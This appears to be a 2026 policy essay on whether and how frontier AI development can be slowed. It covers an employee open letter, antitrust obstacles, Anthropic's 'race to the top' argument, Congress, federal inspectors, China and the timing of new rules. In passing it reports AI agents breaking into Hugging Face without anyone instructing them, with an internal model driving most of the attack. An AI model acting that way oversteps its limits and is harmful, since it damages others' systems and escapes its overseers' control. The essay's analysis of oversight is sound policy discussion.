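Many investors openly oppose a slowdown. According to Platformer, they dismiss calls for one as an attempt by the winners to write rules in their own favour, while accepting that AI will probably cause power cuts, "transportation chaos" and worse. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted that the White House wanted the industry to police itself. Some of them have a fair point about rules that favour large companies, but they would also lose money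 if development slowed.

### What employees say

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, describes the same trap as the two-company example. It says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The Decoder stresses that the signatories wanted tools for slowing down together, not an immediate pause. In the example, this would mean making rushing detectable before anyone decides whether to punish it.

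The letter came out with 1,224 signatures and later reached nearly 1,400. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz cites a first-evening count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Those shares are small, but the head counts come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and accountants. Far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

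Signing the letter took little courage, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. The letter is therefore weak evidence of a staff revolt, but good evidence that the leaders of two fierce rivals see the race as a problem they can't solve alone. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. An agreement among the other four of the five best-known developers would leave xAI free to earn the 4.

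Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks development should stop, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it played down the danger. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing would close it, and wouldn't open their statement with how much it might improve commuting. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the criticism but thinks stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

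American antitrust law could also stop companies from slowing down together. It forbids competitors to agree to hold back production, and an agreement to delay new models could look like that. One OpenAI signatory raised this concern. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless asked the developers to agree on a pace among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, even though they had just passed laws for that purpose. The Justice Department could tell the companies in advance that it wouldn't sue over a particular agreement, or Congress could exempt the agreement from antitrust law.

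Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer. On November 24, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

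Mills had more than two dozen unnamed sources at or around companies that employ about 16,000 people. That is enough to show that the argument is happening, but not how many employees are on each side. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold back even when that was expensive, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

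One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in supports this, because an internal model drove most of that attack. Much of the law applies only when a company offers a model to others, so the most dangerous models would also face the weakest legal oversight. A company that used such a model to design the next one would still be racing, and fewer outsiders would be able to see it.

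### Does a careful company have to stay in front?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) why people who fear AI would build it. He argues that refusing would deny everyone the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. So Anthropic tries to develop AI carefully and still succeed commercially, which should push rivals to compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

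The two-company example somewhat supports this argument, because a careful company that earns 1 while its rival earns 4 will eventually run out of money or staff, leaving only the reckless one. Rivals have also copied Anthropic. Other companies published safety frameworks after it did, and OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators a month after METR's team started work at Anthropic.

But every developer can make the same argument, and several have. Their founders were worried about a race, and each new company added another competitor to it. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to control the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a better guardian than either.

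The argument that a company has to stay in front in order to be careful also has no obvious stopping point. A company that follows it can never be more careful than the race allows, and Anthropic's dropped promise to pause suggests that it has reached that limit at least once. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says he isn't sure what the right choice is in such circumstances, but he is sure that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Karpf doesn't think the industry should set its own pace.

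The harshest criticism came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit the company. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of Hugging Face, as well as Soares.

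They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they rarely agree on anything about AI. That makes the statement more interesting as a judgment of Anthropic's marketing but less useful as a guide to what should happen next. Soares wants Anthropic to stop, while Verdon presumably wants it to give up asking for regulation. No bill could satisfy both, and the statement doesn't propose one.

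Anthropic's defence against this kind of charge is that the danger depends on how a company builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because careful training, good safeguards, a willingness to hold a model back and sensible law all reduce it. This is true, and most of the signatories would probably accept it, but they doubt that Anthropic will hold back when it matters.

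Two kinds of evidence could settle that doubt. One is how much of its lead Anthropic gives up for safety. The delay it described to Mills counts in its favour, but how much depends on how long the delay lasted and whether a rival gained from it. The other is what the company asks legislators for. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, contained nothing on pacing, although Amodei had called for pacing a month earlier. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the ideas were too new to have become policy language. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants.

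Amodei's November principles for legislation include a speed limit on self-improving AI, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines in detail. If Anthropic's lobbyists bring bill text for that speed limit to the new Congress, the company's critics will have a weaker case.

### The president and Congress

President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, Duball reports. He told reporters in September that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because of their complexity, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. Those agencies are good at catching people, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone telling them to.

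Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control on January 3, 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely but will still need Trump's signature. If he vetoes it, supporters will need two-thirds of both houses to override him, including many Republicans. They could attach AI rules to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

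Members of Congress have now seen colleagues defy the AI industry and keep their seats, even though campaign money was supposed to scare politicians away from AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group funded by Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, raised $125 million in 2025 for candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. According to Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, although AI didn't seem to decide many races. The effect of the money is hard to judge because the election was so one-sided that many of the winners would have won without it.

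Federal preemption of state AI laws has been the hardest issue to settle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order setting up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by order; only Congress or the courts can.

Much of the industry wants Congress to override state laws more than it wants anything else from Congress, so legislators could offer this in return for the industry's support. The three bills now before Congress would leave state laws in place, which makes them better for safety but gives companies less reason to support them. An obvious compromise is to override state laws only once equally strong federal rules are in force. If the override came first and the federal safety law took 18 months to start,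 large developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have today.

The companies don't agree on what to ask for either. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared proposals from five of them and found that the most important disagreement was over slowing down. Anthropic says it would let a new agency block a model, while OpenAI doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. The industry body Google proposes would let developers certify their own models. Meta rejects review before release but offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff. A member of Congress who doesn't want to act can therefore cite a company that objects to whatever is proposed.

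### Inspectors and secrets

Someone has to check that developers obey whatever law Congress passes. Five developers that each release a major model every 110 days produce about 17 a year. If testing each model takes ten people six weeks, testing all 17 takes about 22 full-time staff. Putting six evaluators inside each company, as METR has at Anthropic, takes another 30. The six weeks is a guess, but these figures suggest that the government needs only about 50 exceptional people.

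Most federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000 a year. A researcher with $4 million in shares that vest over four years earns five times that from the shares alone. Paying 50 people $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.25% of the revenue of one developer with $20 billion in sales. Congress already lets several financial regulators set their own pay and charge the firms they oversee. The harder problem is that the few people who could do the inspections already work for the developers and the outside evaluators. Hiring METR's best staff would give the government better inspectors but weaken METR.

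The administration won't publish its framework for testing AI models, which makes it difficult to tell how well the government is testing them now. Congress can't judge whether to replace the framework with a law, researchers can't point out mistakes in the tests, and states can't copy what works. The administration could publish the number of models tested and the general standard for passing without helping anyone carry out an attack.

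The election will probably change congressional oversight sooner than it changes the law. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony, and from January the chairs will be Democrats. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on such matters, expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). OpenAI could ignore 20 House Democrats when they asked why it had dismissed three safety researchers, but it will find that harder when Democrats run the committees. The administration can still resist demands for its own records, and court fights over those can last years.

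### China

Some opponents of a slowdown are more concerned about competition between countries than between companies. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's posts about winning the AI race. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the United States could lose its lead by delaying a release "even by a month". According to Axios, American developers and officials also fear that Chinese models, which anyone can download, are catching up with American ones.

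If the United States' lead over China is so small that a one-month delay would end it, a single theft would end it too, and the country should worry more about security than speed. If each release had to wait a month for review, the delays wouldn't accumulate as long as developers trained their next model while officials tested the last one. The tenth model would arrive a month late, just as the first did. A limit on training speed, however, would put the country that accepts it further behind every year. The United States could therefore license releases without China's agreement, but slowing development alone would be much harder.

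Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means. Turning a slightly better model into military power also takes factories, energy, minerals and allies. If AI becomes powerful enough that none of those matter, he asks why we should assume the United States will still control it. Leavy's argument needs an answer to that question, because a country gains little by winning the race with a model it can't control.

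Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this agreement in the written statements. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

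The incident channel may be the most useful of these. No regulator can fine a country that rushes, so each side has to watch what the other does and respond. A working channel would give them some practice at sharing bad news.

### Rules that start several models later

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello. To show how slow they are, the table counts the major models that one developer, releasing one every 110 days, would release between December 5, 2026, and the start of each rule.

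| Date | What starts | Major models by then |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Deadline for companies to hire auditors under the White House pledge | 0 |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's law and the first part of Illinois's | 0 |
| August 2, 2027 | EU duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 |
| December 28, 2027 | Deadline for rules under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, if the president signed it on July 1, 2027 | 3 |
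| January 1, 2028 | Frameworks and outside audits in Illinois | 3 |
| January 1, 2029 | Most of the SAFE AI Act, if the president signed it on July 1, 2027 | 6, with a seventh due within two weeks |

The actual interval may be shorter than 110 days. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model on April 7, and customers were using Claude Fable 5 by June 11, when Fortune (2026) reported complaints about its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1, by the end of the month.

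A law that lets officials update its tests could still work well on the seventh model, though one that names a particular test or computing threshold could be out of date by then. The delay matters more because any of those six models might be able to do serious harm in the meantime. Officials would then have to rely on the emergency power that SAFE would grant almost at once, with few of the standards and staff they would need to use it well.

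The date, January 1, 2029, also creates a political problem because it falls 19 days before the next president takes office. Trump's officials would write most of the rules, and the next administration would enforce or rewrite them. A president who disliked the law could do a lot of damage in 18 months just by hiring slowly.

Some delay is necessary because an agency has to recruit people, draft standards and consult the public. But many duties don't need a new standard. Congress could pass a law that gives developers 90 days to start keeping complete logs, reporting loss of control and admitting government evaluators. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, and the large developers managed to publish their frameworks.

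### Accidents, elections and agreements

An accident could overcome the president's opposition faster than anything else. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on drug safety had made little progress when Americans learned in July 1962 how narrowly they had escaped thalidomide. Both houses passed a stronger version unanimously, and it was law by October. Congress could move so quickly because the bill already existed. Congress now has three AI bills to choose from, and the 1962 precedent is a good reason to finish drafting them even if none can pass this year.

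An accident would probably have to hurt people before it led to a federal law. The Hugging Face break-in frightened people in the industry and led to hearings, lawsuits and a White House pledge, but five months later Congress has not passed one. Laws written after a disaster also tend to address only that kind of disaster. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, Congress would probably regulate agents that hack, which would not protect teenagers from manipulative chatbots or job applicants from biased hiring tools.

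The 2026 election removed one obstacle, since Democrats can now investigate the companies and refuse to bring up a bill that only overrides state law. The next presidential election could remove another, the threat of a veto. Neither election would make investors more patient, and a new president would face the same stock market and fear of China.

An agreement among the developers could take away their excuse that a rival will rush, if xAI joined and the government promised not to treat the agreement as a cartel. An agreement between the United States and China would answer the strongest objection to limits on training. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators took ten days to settle a treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but scientists had spent the previous five years working out which explosions they could detect from abroad. The treaty left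 out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how to inspect them, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades.

Even if leaders wanted an agreement on AI now, they could not yet check that the other side was keeping it, because AI development, like an underground nuclear test, is hard to detect from outside. Researchers also told Mills that they still don't know how to control the most advanced models, and an agreement, an election or an accident would not give them that knowledge.
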